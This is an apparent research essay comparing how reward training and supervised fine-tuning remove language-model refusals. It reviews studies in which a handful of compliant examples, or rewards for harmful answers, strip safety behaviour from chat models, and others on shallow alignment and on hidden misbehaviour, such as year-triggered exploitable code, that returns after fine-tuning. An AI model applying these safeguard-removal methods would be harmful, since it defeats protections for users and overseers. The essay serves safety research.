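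After a few stings from striped bees with double wings, a beekeeper might decide that stripes are the problem and avoid all striped bees. This prevents further stings, but it also keeps the beekeeper from discovering that striped bees with single wings are friendly. Every hive the beekeeper opens confirms the rule. But the beekeeper leaves half the hives closed when only a quarter are dangerous, and so gives up a third of the honey that could be collected safely.

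Some players learned about a hive only if they opened it, while others learned about every hive. In a final test without feedback, the groups compared as follows:

| Result | Feedback only on opened hives | Feedback on every hive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Choices that fitted a one-feature rule | 83% | 74% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (the true share was 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |
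| Players who identified the right two features | 22.9% | 40.4% |

The last two differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first two are stronger evidence that restricted feedback encouraged people to settle on an oversimplified rule. Players with restricted feedback opened more hives than the others at the beginning, presumably because they had no other way to learn, so they were not especially timid. They stopped exploring before they found the exception to their rule.

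Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. The simulated learner fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the hives it opened, but avoided it when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected hives. The trap therefore arose because the learner's beliefs determined which hives it learned about, not because it received too little feedback overall.

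Selective sampling alone was not enough to trap the model in the simulation. When the researchers turned off its tendency to concentrate on features that had seemed useful, it escaped the trap even with restricted feedback, though it learned more slowly. Bad luck was enough to mislead the learner in the example with +4 and −2. In the simulation, each variety gave the same outcome each time, so the model could go permanently wrong only if it also ignored a relevant feature.

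In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people reliably fell into this trap, even when the experimenters changed the task in ways that should have helped. Fewer than a quarter of people with restricted feedback learned the correct two-feature rule, whereas most people with full feedback did. In later experiments by other researchers, people with restricted feedback often failed to notice when the dangerous combination changed, even after a hint that it might. Those results most closely resemble the case of the dogs whose shocks had stopped, since in both cases the world changed and the learner's behaviour prevented it from finding out.

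Learners who explore more do better. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren tried more options than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned the task's true structure better. Children differ from adults in many other ways, so we can't attribute all of their advantage to exploration.

### Seeing the payoff or copying the choice

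Feedback on unchosen options is the closest human counterpart to supervised fine-tuning data, because in both cases someone else supplies data about something the learner would have avoided. People who got feedback only on the beans they chose kept believing that good beans were bad. People who got full feedback played the same game and showed no special tendency to make this mistake. Someone who saw only the second group might conclude that false negative beliefs don't last in people, which was untrue of the first group. The argument from easily removed refusals relies on a similar inference.

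The comparison is imperfect, though, because the bean players and beekeepers who got full feedback had it from the start. It prevented false beliefs from becoming established, whereas fine-tuning removes refusals that already exist. To match fine-tuning, the experimenters would have had to let people settle into avoiding a good option before showing them the payoffs they had been missing.

Full feedback also shows players the result they would have got from a bean they rejected, whereas fine-tuning gives the model only an answer to copy. Watching another person choose is more like fine-tuning in this respect.

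Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, tested whether people who had fallen into a learning trap could escape by observing a partner who followed the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most remained trapped. The main difficulty seems to have been working out the partner's rule from their choices. Someone who sees a partner open a hive of striped bees may not understand why, and nothing forces them to do the same.

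Supervised fine-tuning skips this step because the model doesn't have to work out why anyone would give the demonstrated answer. So we should expect demonstrations to change a model more reliably than they change a person, even if avoidance would last equally long in both without demonstrations.

### Learning from the options that remain

In the worked example, the learner finds out nothing about the risky option from the safe option's payoffs. In other settings, a learner may generalise, so that its experience with an option it still uses changes how it treats one it avoids.

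The bean experiments tested part of this by including beans that players had never seen. Players judged a new bean by its resemblance to familiar ones but gave more weight to resemblance to bad beans, so they tended to call a bean bad when it was equally similar to good and bad ones. They did this even with full feedback, when they knew the good beans as well as the bad ones, so missing information can't explain it. The neural network showed no such bias once the researchers allowed for its poorer knowledge of good beans, so the human players seem to have added some caution of their own.

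Generalisation helped to trap the beekeepers, because they extended a warning about some striped bees to all striped bees. It could also have the opposite effect. Good experiences with similar options might make an avoided one seem more attractive, so the learner might try it again without any new information about it. None of these experiments isolated that effect. It could matter a good deal for language models, because a model uses the same parameters for all its answers. Training on the answers it does give might change how often it refuses, even if it never samples a compliant answer to a harmful request.

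## A near-certain refusal under reward and under demonstrations

The learner that gave up on the risky option kept an estimate of that option's value. The training methods that matter here change the probabilities of a language model's answers directly, without giving it such an estimate, so we need a new calculation to see how long the model keeps avoiding an answer.

Take one harmful request, and suppose the model has only two possible answers to it. It complies with probability p and refuses with probability 1 − p. A single adjustable score, s, determines p:

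p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

At s = 0 the two answers are equally likely. At s = −9.2 the model complies about once in 10,000 tries. A small increase in s raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase.

Let D be the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing. The average reward in on-policy training is then the reward for refusing plus pD, and it changes with s at the rate p(1 − p)D. This rate is the gradient, and training moves s in proportion to it. SFT on a compliant answer raises the logarithm of p instead, which changes with s at the rate p(1 − p)/p. So the two gradients are:

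On-policy training: p(1 − p)D

SFT on compliance: 1 − p

With p = 0.0001 and D = 1, the first is about 0.0001 and the second is almost 1, so the demonstration pushes 10,000 times as hard.

To measure this in training, suppose s moves continuously at a speed equal to the gradient, with the same step size for both methods, so one unit of training at a gradient of 1 raises s by 1. Getting from p to 0.5 then takes (1 − p)/p + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) − p/(1 − p) units under reward and 1 + ln((1 − p)/p) − p/(1 − p) units under demonstrations.

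| Compliance rate at the start | Units under reward (D = 1) | Units under demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 14.8 |

Making compliance ten times rarer at the start multiplies the training needed under reward by about ten, but adds only 2.3 units under demonstrations. Under reward, almost all of the training takes place while compliance is still rare. In the fourth row, raising p from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes about 9,000 of the 10,017 units.

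The reason is easier to see if the model learns from one answer at a time, earning 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. It writes 10,000 answers on average before it first complies. That answer raises s by about 1, which makes compliance 2.7 times as likely. The next compliant answer takes about 3,700 more attempts, whereas ten demonstrations are enough under SFT.

These numbers aren't forecasts for a real model. The starting rate of 0.0001 is an assumption, and how often a given chat model complies has to be measured. The optimisers developers use also enlarge small gradients, which would narrow the gap, although they can't enlarge a gradient of zero.

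But the calculation is enough to show that step 4 of the fine-tuning argument does not hold in general. Step 4 is the claim that if penalty-trained avoidance persisted, brief fine-tuning would not remove it. In the calculation, a refusal persists through thousands of units of training under reward, but about ten units of training on demonstrations remove it.

### Lifting the penalty and punishing the refusal

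If the developers only remove the penalty, as the experimenters did with the dogs, then D = 0, so the gradient is zero and the model keeps refusing forever, even at p = 0.2. The model has no belief to revise, unlike a person who keeps visiting a harmless coffee shop and changes their mind about it.

The formula also doesn't depend on how p became small, so a refusal learned from demonstrations would last exactly as long under reward as one learned from penalties, provided the model complied equally rarely in both cases. A refusal that lasted under reward would therefore not by itself show that penalties create more lasting avoidance than other training does.

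Punishing refusal works no faster than rewarding compliance. If refusing earns −1 and complying earns 0, D is again 1 and the training again takes 10,017 units. The model refuses, and so is punished, nearly every time, but each punished refusal raises s by only p. When one answer has almost all the probability, lowering its score slightly hardly changes anything. Rewarding compliance produces a large change in s very rarely, while punishing refusal produces a tiny change almost every time, and the averages are equal.

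So something besides a lack of samples also protects a near-certain answer in this kind of learner. By contrast, the learner with the +4 and −2 payoffs would have lowered its estimate of its safe option if that option had started to bring penalties, and it would soon have tried the other one.

Raising the stakes to D = 100 reduces the 10,017 units to about 100, but unlike the bean players, the model can't respond to the stakes until it has complied.

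### Why demonstrations get through

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, give an identity that explains the difference. They rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model were learning from its own samples. In this form, the supplied answer earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and training divides each reward by the probability of the answer:

SFT gradient = average over the model's own answers of (1 if it is the supplied answer, otherwise 0) ÷ (its probability) × (gradient of the log of its probability)

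In the two-answer model, the supplied answer is compliance. The model would sample it a fraction p of the time, its reward is divided by p, and each sample pushes s by 1 − p before that scaling. The average push is therefore p × (1/p) × (1 − p) = 1 − p. The factor 1/p exactly cancels the rarity of the answer, so the sampling bottleneck disappears under SFT.

SFT doesn't actually sample the answer and then divide by its probability, and Wu and colleagues call the reinforcement-learning form "a theoretical lens". But the algebra is sound, and Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *GFT*. The claim that SFT involves no reward could therefore be misread. SFT can be described as reinforcement, but the reward goes to one exact text that somebody chose, regardless of what that text would have earned in use.

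Wu and colleagues regard the division as a defect. It produces very large updates for improbable answers, and they think this is one reason why SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning. Their remedy is to multiply by the probability again, which happens to test the cancellation. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on worked solutions and measured its average score on five benchmarks:

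| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.92 |
| Ordinary SFT | 18.01 |
| SFT multiplied by the probability of the whole solution | 15.75 |
| SFT multiplied by the probability of each token | 31.58 |

The third row is the relevant one. Multiplying by the probability of the whole answer turns 1 − p into p(1 − p), the gradient under reward, and the model learned essentially nothing. Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to the extremely small probability of a full solution.

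The last row shows that the same idea can work very well when applied to individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. A single token of a solution is rarely so improbable. Even this version failed when the model lacked the knowledge. On a set of factual questions, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while the token-by-token version lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method reinforces the model's existing beliefs. None of these experiments involved refusals, but they show that a model can fail to learn from correct answers when each answer's effect on training depends on how likely the model already was to give it.

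Real answers have many tokens, which gives demonstrations a second advantage that the two-answer model leaves out. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, note that SFT pushes up the score of each demonstrated token by 1 minus its probability, so the least expected tokens get the strongest push. They also note that the contexts "remain teacher-forced", meaning that the model predicts each token after reading the demonstration's earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself.

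Suppose a model begins a compliant answer once in 10,000 tries, but then gives each following token a probability of 0.9. SFT then applies a push of 0.9999 to the first token and 0.1 to each of the others. It pushes most strongly where compliance and refusal diverge, and it also trains the model on the rest of an answer that it would almost never have started.

However, Li and colleagues warn that an improbable token may be valuable new information or a mistake, and SFT pushes the model equally hard towards it in both cases. How quickly a behaviour gives way to demonstrations therefore depends less on how firmly earlier training established it than one might think.

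### Groups with nothing to compare

The formula p(1 − p)D describes an average over very many samples. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of a small group, where the shortage becomes visible. GRPO then usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

If all eight answers in a group are refusals and all refusals earn the same reward, every answer earns the average reward, so there is no update. *Where Groups Split* (2026) contains a proof that this holds with or without the division. Punishing refusals doesn't help, because eight equal punishments also leave every answer at the average.

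If each answer complies with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one compliant answer is 1 − (1 − p)^8. This is 83% at p = 0.2, 0.8% at p = 0.001, and 0.08%, or one group in 1,250, at p = 0.0001. A group in which all eight answers comply also leaves nothing to compare, but at such low rates this almost never happens.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold success rate below which most groups produce no update, about 8% for groups of eight. In the paper's experiments, which rewarded correct answers, 85% of groups produced no update at the worst point of training. A more general bound relates the size of the update to the entropy of the model's outputs.

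Dividing by the standard deviation compensates a little for the rarity of compliant answers. A single compliant answer among seven refusals gets a value of √7, or about 2.6, instead of the 0.875 it would get from subtraction alone. For small p, this makes learning roughly 2.6 times as fast as in the two-answer formula, but the speed is still proportional to p. The division also cancels the benefit of a larger reward, since with only two possible rewards, a compliant answer gets the same value whether its reward is 100 or 1.

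Several papers from 2026 describe this problem in safety training, mostly for models that comply too often. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO on 30 prompts produced no learning, and the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect equal rewards were the cause, because a model given safety instructions can easily produce eight clean refusals in a row, but they did not report how many groups had equal rewards. The larger set also differs in other ways.

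*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out prompts on which the model always succeeds or always fails, because they give zero gradient. This saves computation without losing any updates. But applying the same rule while rewarding compliance would remove the requests that the model always refuses, and those refusals could then change only through effects that spread from training on other prompts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied the failure most closely. They used GRPO to make reasoning models safer, with a reward that depended only on whether an answer was safe. In half of the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model and a bonus for high entropy still affect the model. On difficult prompts, unsafe answers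 stayed common, and the bonus made their meanings more varied.

An entropy bonus slightly changes what I said about lifting the penalty. In the two-answer model, it pushes towards compliance even when D = 0, because a model that sometimes complies is less predictable than one that always refuses. At p = 0.0001 and full weight, this push is about nine times as strong as the push from a reward of 1, but it is still only about 0.0009. A real model can also raise its entropy without complying, by refusing in more varied words.

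Chen and colleagues then added a safe answer for the model to imitate on each harmful prompt. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe samples from 24.34% to 49.74%. A version without the supplied answers reached 50.38% after they changed the rewards for harmless prompts and limited how far the model could drift on those prompts, so supplied answers were evidently not the only way to get more safe samples. Adding them to that version still cut the average error on the benchmarks (harmful answers and needless refusals combined) from 4.68% to 1.88%.

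### How a model can get past the bottleneck

The two-answer model is harsher than real training in at least two ways, because it has only two rewards and treats one prompt in isolation.

A graded reward can give partial credit to answers between refusal and full compliance. Suppose a model fully complies once in 10,000 tries but gives a cautious partial answer once in 20, and the partial answer gets a reward of 0.3. About a third of all groups of eight tries will contain at least one partial answer. Training makes these answers common, and a model that often answers in part may answer in full more often than before, so training can move toward full compliance gradually without first having to sample a full answer.

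But when graded rewards differ within a group, the resulting update isn't necessarily useful. If every answer is a refusal and one earns more for being more polite, the update favours polite refusal. Chen and colleagues note that some unsafe answers can likewise earn more than others and so become more likely. Such updates may be why three general remedies for equal rewards that they tested gave average errors of 16.1% to 16.5%, slightly worse than the 15.5% of ordinary GRPO.

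Reward can also weaken a near-certain refusal through the parameters the model shares across requests. Suppose that developers reward compliance on 1,000 harmful requests. The model complies with 950 of them once in 10,000 tries, and with the other 50 one time in five. In one pass, with eight responses sampled per request, the 50 easier requests give about 42 groups that contain both compliance and refusal, which the model can learn from. The 950 harder ones give fewer than one such group on average. If what the model learns on the easier requests carries over, it will become more likely to comply with the harder ones before it has sampled a compliant response to them.

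Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, found that training carries over between prompts, at least when it pushes towards refusal. They used GRPO with eight samples to teach a small Qwen model to reason about safety before answering. For harmful prompts, the reward fell gradually as an automatic moderator judged the answer more harmful. When they trained only on harmful prompts, the model's reasoning deteriorated and it began to refuse harmless requests as well. Mixing in harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, preserved the reasoning, and this carried over to harmful prompts. Their experiments don't show how much compliance would spread from one harmful request to another.

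Kim and colleagues also began with a short run of SFT on about 3,600 examples. They stopped it early so that the model's answers would stay varied enough for reinforcement learning to select among them. Gan and colleagues add supplied answers to the groups. In their mathematics experiments, each group of eight contained one expert solution, three solutions from a stronger model and four from the model in training. Every group therefore included an answer worth imitating, even if the model would rarely have found one by itself.

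### A model that never refused

The bottleneck also occurs in reverse, when a model complies with a request that its developers want it to refuse. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to disguise harmful requests, for example as fiction, and collected about 800 disguised requests that had worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used GRPO, with six answers per prompt, to train the Llama model to refuse these requests, and mixed in about 800 undisguised requests that it already refused.

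Compliance earned 0, and a refusal earned at least 0.55, with up to 0.45 more for quality. Most answers to the undisguised requests were refusals, whose rewards could still differ by quality. When the requests were disguised, most answers complied and earned the same reward, 0. Markasserithodi and colleagues call this "the GRPO variance problem" and write that safety-trained models are too confident for GRPO to get much signal.

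Even so, the trained model refused 48% of the disguised requests, up from 0%. In the two-answer model, a refusal rate of exactly zero can never rise, so this increase needs an explanation. The starting rate may not have been exactly zero. The researchers had picked these requests because the model complied with them, and it might have refused some on another try. If it refused a given request 1% of the time, about 6% of groups of six responses to that request would contain a refusal. Practice in refusing the undisguised requests may also have carried over to the disguised ones. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Because of how the requests were selected, part of the rise might also have appeared without any training if the researchers had asked again.

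GRPO alone left about half of the disguised requests unrefused, so the researchers added a second stage, in which they sampled several answers to each disguised request and kept the best refusal. For this stage they raised the temperature, a setting that makes improbable answers more likely, from 0.8 to 1.5. In the two-answer model, an answer that comes up once in 10,000 tries at a temperature of 1 comes up once in 100,000 at 0.8 and once in 465 at 1.5. The only drawback is that some of the sampled answers are worse and have to be discarded.

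For some requests, even this produced no refusal, so another language model wrote one. SFT on all of these refusals, together with ordinary helpful answers, made the Llama model refuse more reliably. The researchers had to collect or write the refusals first because, they say, SFT "needs explicit targets that do not exist a priori" for requests the model still complies with.

The Llama model hardly ever refused disguised requests, although it had not learned an aversion to refusing them. That rarity alone was enough to make learning from reward slow and supplied examples necessary. The same should hold for compliance in a model that hardly ever complies, whether penalties or demonstrations made compliance rare.

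## Refusals removed by supplied examples

In 2023, several groups of researchers found that a handful of supplied answers is enough to strip a chat model of its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, worked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose developers had used both demonstrations and RLHF to make them safe. They ran SFT on harmful requests paired with answers that complied, then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating:

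| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates for Llama. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports success rates of up to 95% on GPT-4 with 340 examples. The fine-tuned GPT-4 did about as well as the original on standard benchmarks, so the training largely preserved its general abilities. Fine-tuning still works against commercial models whose providers screen the training data. In *No, of Course I Can!* (2026), Kazdan, Puri and colleagues report success rates of 57% on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku.

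The models in these tests always chose the most probable next token, so the "before" column does not measure the compliance rate p. A model with a 40% chance of starting to comply and a 60% chance of starting to refuse would appear to always refuse. Some of the jump in the table could therefore come from a fairly modest shift in probabilities.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues used ten examples with no harmful content to train the models to play an obedient assistant that readily agrees to harmless requests. When the researchers then gave the models harmful requests in that role, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

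This complicates the reply to the fine-tuning argument that SFT supplies the compliant answers. Here SFT supplied only a role and a way of starting, and the models produced the harmful content themselves. The reply still holds because somebody else chose the outputs the models learned from, but those outputs evidently don't have to include the behaviour the model has been avoiding.

### Refusals in the first few words

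Three of the same researchers later worked out why so little is needed. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had not yet had any safety training. They measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each token of harmful answers to the 330 test requests, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did.

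The opening words of an answer also strongly affect the rest of it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. When the researchers made the base model start with "I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin like this don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than how an answer begins.

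In the reverse test, the researchers started the chat model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, and the model went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens supplied, it did so in 57.0% of cases. They did not change any weights, so the model must already have been able to write these answers.

This explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. When the researchers repeated the 100-example experiment on Llama, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model assigns the lowest probability to a compliant example. Ten examples could change how a model's answers begin, but they couldn't have taught it what it needs to answer requests in 11 categories.

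### Why training rarely reaches the later words

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. People who write demonstrations don't write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

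The second reason is that the sampling bottleneck also affected the training that created the refusals. Refusing early preserves the model's ability to comply, much as Solomon and Wynne thought that jumping early preserves a dog's fear.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical account that doesn't depend on harmful openings being rare. Suppose that training lowers the average harm of a model's own answers. Young shows that the gradient at each position in an answer is

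average over the preceding tokens of Cov(expected harm after this token, gradient of the log of this token's probability)

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. If every answer that opens by agreeing ends up harmful and every answer that opens with a refusal ends up harmless, the opening determines the harm, so the first token gets a training signal. By the tenth token of an agreeing answer, the expected harm is 1 whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and the next token gets no signal. Young calls the point where the harm is settled the harm horizon, and proves that tokens beyond it get no gradient from the penalty. Their probabilities stay close to those of the base model.

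On this account, more data or longer training of the same kind would not help, because the objective does not push the later tokens to change. The proof holds when the opening of an answer fully determines its harm score, but the openings of real answers don't always do so. When Qi and colleagues supplied ten harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat finished with a harmful answer 51.5% of the time, so those tokens left much of the harm undetermined. Young's weaker result for such cases is that the gradient at a token shrinks as that token determines less of the harm.

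For this model, the rarity of harmful openings may matter more than the horizon. Later tokens could have received a useful signal, but the model would seldom have reached them. We can't be sure, because the 51.5% describes the model after safety training, and the balance may have been different during training. Young also analyses a fixed prompt and tests nothing on a real model.

### What a supplied answer teaches

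The easy removal of refusals is evidence that a model's weights change readily when it trains on examples of compliance, and that the model had kept the ability to give compliant answers. It does not show how long the refusals would have lasted without those examples.

Response prevention acts on the animal's expectations and changes its behaviour indirectly, which is one reason avoidance can return afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the behaviour directly, without giving the model an outcome to learn from.

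In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 examples of refusal. The share of harmful answers was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusals. This fits well with a model that copies its training examples, since such a model should move towards the mixture it is given. If the model had instead been learning that compliance was now safe, the refusals should have made little difference, because someone else's refusal is not evidence that compliance is dangerous.

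### Whether the refusals were too shallow to last

A defender of the fine-tuning argument could accept all this and still reply that if refusals occupy only the first few tokens, perhaps they were never deep enough to persist under any kind of training, and SFT was just the first kind to reveal it. This reply is consistent with the 2023 paper's conclusion that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

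Easy removal by fine-tuning is poor evidence that a refusal was shallow, since fine-tuning has also removed a much deeper one. In 2025, Qi and colleagues deepened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. After this training, when supplied with 40 harmful tokens, the model went on to give a harmful answer in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still made it comply with harmful requests.

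Depth could make a large difference under reward. Suppose a model begins a compliant answer once in 10,000 tries and finishes it either 57.0% of the time, like the original Llama, or 4.5% of the time, like the deepened one. Putting the resulting compliance rates into the earlier formulas gives the training needed to reach a rate of 0.5:

| Refusal | Compliance rate at the start | Units under reward | Units under demonstrations |
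|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.000057 | 17,600 | 10.8 |
| Deep | 0.0000045 | 222,000 | 13.3 |

The deep refusal lasts about 13 times as long as the shallow one under reward, but barely longer under demonstrations. Even the shallow refusal lasts for thousands of units under reward, because how long it lasts depends on how rarely the model gets past the opening, not on the opening's length in tokens. The starting rate of one in 10,000 is again an assumption, and a model may continue its own openings differently from supplied ones.

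Some evidence suggests that the real rate was higher. When the researchers varied how randomly Llama-2-7B-Chat chose its tokens, they obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the test requests. A model that complies this readily under slightly different sampling might soon comply during training that rewards compliance, too. So the defender may be right that this model's refusals would not have lasted, but the evidence for that comes from sampling the model's own answers, and the ease of SFT adds little to it.

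In another test, the researchers left the refusals as they were and fine-tuned on the same kind of harmful examples, but limited how far training could shift the probabilities of the first five tokens of a response. After ordinary SFT, Llama gave harmful answers to 88.9% of the test requests and Gemma to 81.6%. With the limit, the figures were 4.6% and 1.9%, and in most cases the models still learned harmless tasks about as well as without it. This confirms that ordinary SFT removes refusals mainly by changing the opening of the response. It doesn't show that refusals are robust, because the limit restricted changes to the tokens that contain them.

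### Removed or only covered

If the model's tendency to comply persisted while it was refusing, its tendency to refuse might also persist after SFT makes it comply. Step 3 of the fine-tuning argument is that SFT *removes* refusals, but the tests show only that the model stops giving them.

Testing a model only on plain harmful requests can make its refusals look almost intact when they aren't. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a few added words. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the added words.

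He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, looked for a hidden behaviour by measuring how easily it comes back. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on code with security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They then suppressed this behaviour with 500 safety prompts. Some copies of the model got SFT on safe answers, and others got GRPO with a reward for safe answers, in some cases after a short run of SFT. Finally, they fine-tuned every copy on the flawed code again. For comparison, they also trained the original model, which had never had the behaviour, on the same code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

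| Model | Before the flawed code | After 500 examples | After 2,000 | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 2.5% | 16.3% | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Suppressed by SFT | 3.6% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Suppressed by SFT, then GRPO | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 10.1% |

GRPO without the SFT did even better, staying below 1% up to 6,000 examples and reaching 3.2% at 18,000. He and colleagues call SFT suppression fragile, and it clearly was compared with GRPO.

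In the first row, SFT seems to have partly covered the behaviour while also giving some lasting protection. If SFT had only covered the behaviour, the behaviour should have returned faster than the original model could learn it from scratch. That happened at 500 examples, but from 2,000 onwards the model suppressed by SFT misbehaved less than the original. The scores come from only eight questions, each asked 100 times, so small differences mean little.

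GRPO did not always outperform SFT. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow wrong hints planted in multiple-choice questions. SFT reduced the rate of hint-following from 70.3% to 6.0%, and GRPO reduced it to 6.3%. After further training on unrelated reasoning problems, the rates were 11.5% and 12.7%, respectively. When they repeated the flawed-code experiment on Qwen3-8B, misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% after either method. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone failed to stop the model following hints and ruined its accuracy. A short run of SFT beforehand fixed the first problem, which He and colleagues attributed to the model writing too few good answers for GRPO to compare.

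Another experiment better supports the idea that SFT acts narrowly. It used a model that followed planted hints and also wrote exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT against the hints cut hint-following from 89.9% to 0.8% but reduced the rate of exploitable code only from 100% to 86.0%. A short run of SFT followed by GRPO against the hints reduced that rate to 41.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. GRPO's advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used a training method that adjusts far fewer parameters.

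He and colleagues also tested their own method, PEARL, which comes closer to response prevention than SFT. It starts the model partway through a misaligned answer, lets it write the rest and scores only what it wrote. The model has to act in a situation it would rarely reach by itself, and its action has a consequence. After this training, the rate of misaligned answers to the open-ended questions stayed at or below 0.1% through all 18,000 examples of flawed code.

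PEARL and GRPO left models that looked similar at first, but supplied examples later affected them differently. This is hard to reconcile with the view that we can learn nothing about earlier training from how easily SFT changes a model. However, the flawed code contained no hostile answers to copy, so the behaviour had to spread from one kind of task to another. When the supplied examples showed the unwanted behaviour itself, as with the planted hints, it partly returned after PEARL too. The harmful examples that overcame the deepened refusals also showed the unwanted behaviour directly.

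He and colleagues didn't study refusals among the behaviours they suppressed, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning removes refusals or only hides them. Researchers could test this with the same design. They would fine-tune a chat model until it complied, then count how many examples of refusal it took to bring the refusals back, and compare that with the number needed to teach a base model that had never learned to refuse. If the chat model needed far fewer, some of its old avoidance must have survived the fine-tuning.

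## Refusals removed by rewarding the model's own answers

In the experiments described so far, someone other than the model wrote or chose the examples that removed its refusals. In *TOKEN BUNCHER*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) also tried removing refusals without supplying any answers. The paper is mainly about a defence called TokenBuncher, but the researchers first tested three ordinary chat models without it.

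The researchers trained each model in two ways on the same 4,000 harmful requests. For SFT, they paired each request with an answer to imitate. GRPO used only the requests; the model wrote four answers to each, and a second model gave higher scores to more harmful answers. Both methods took between 30 and 55 minutes on the same hardware. The researchers repeated the SFT at three learning rates, which control the size of the weight updates.

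They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests that they had not used in training, 400 from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. The table gives the share of answers that a moderation model judged unsafe:

| Model | Test | Before | After SFT (lowest and highest of three runs) | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 13.75% | 23.25–39.75% | 45.75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | StrongREJECT | 9.27% | 32.91–65.18% | 72.52% |
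| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 7.75% | 22.75–44.00% | 45.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 5.75% | 30.03–68.05% | 78.59% |
| Ministral-8B | HarmBench | 21.50% | 42.75–43.75% | 56.50% |
| Ministral-8B | StrongREJECT | 20.13% | 64.86–70.93% | 83.71% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 75.52% for the smallest model on StrongREJECT after GRPO. No whole number of answers out of 313 comes to 75.52%, so 72.52% is probably right.)

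Fewer than 100 updates overcame most of the refusals, even though the models were trained on answers they had sampled themselves. This is much better evidence for the fine-tuning argument than the ease of removing refusals with SFT, because it meets the objection that somebody had to supply the compliant answers. A defender of the argument might suspect that ordinary refusals are too weak to last under any kind of training. That appears to be true of these three models, at least when compliance is rewarded.

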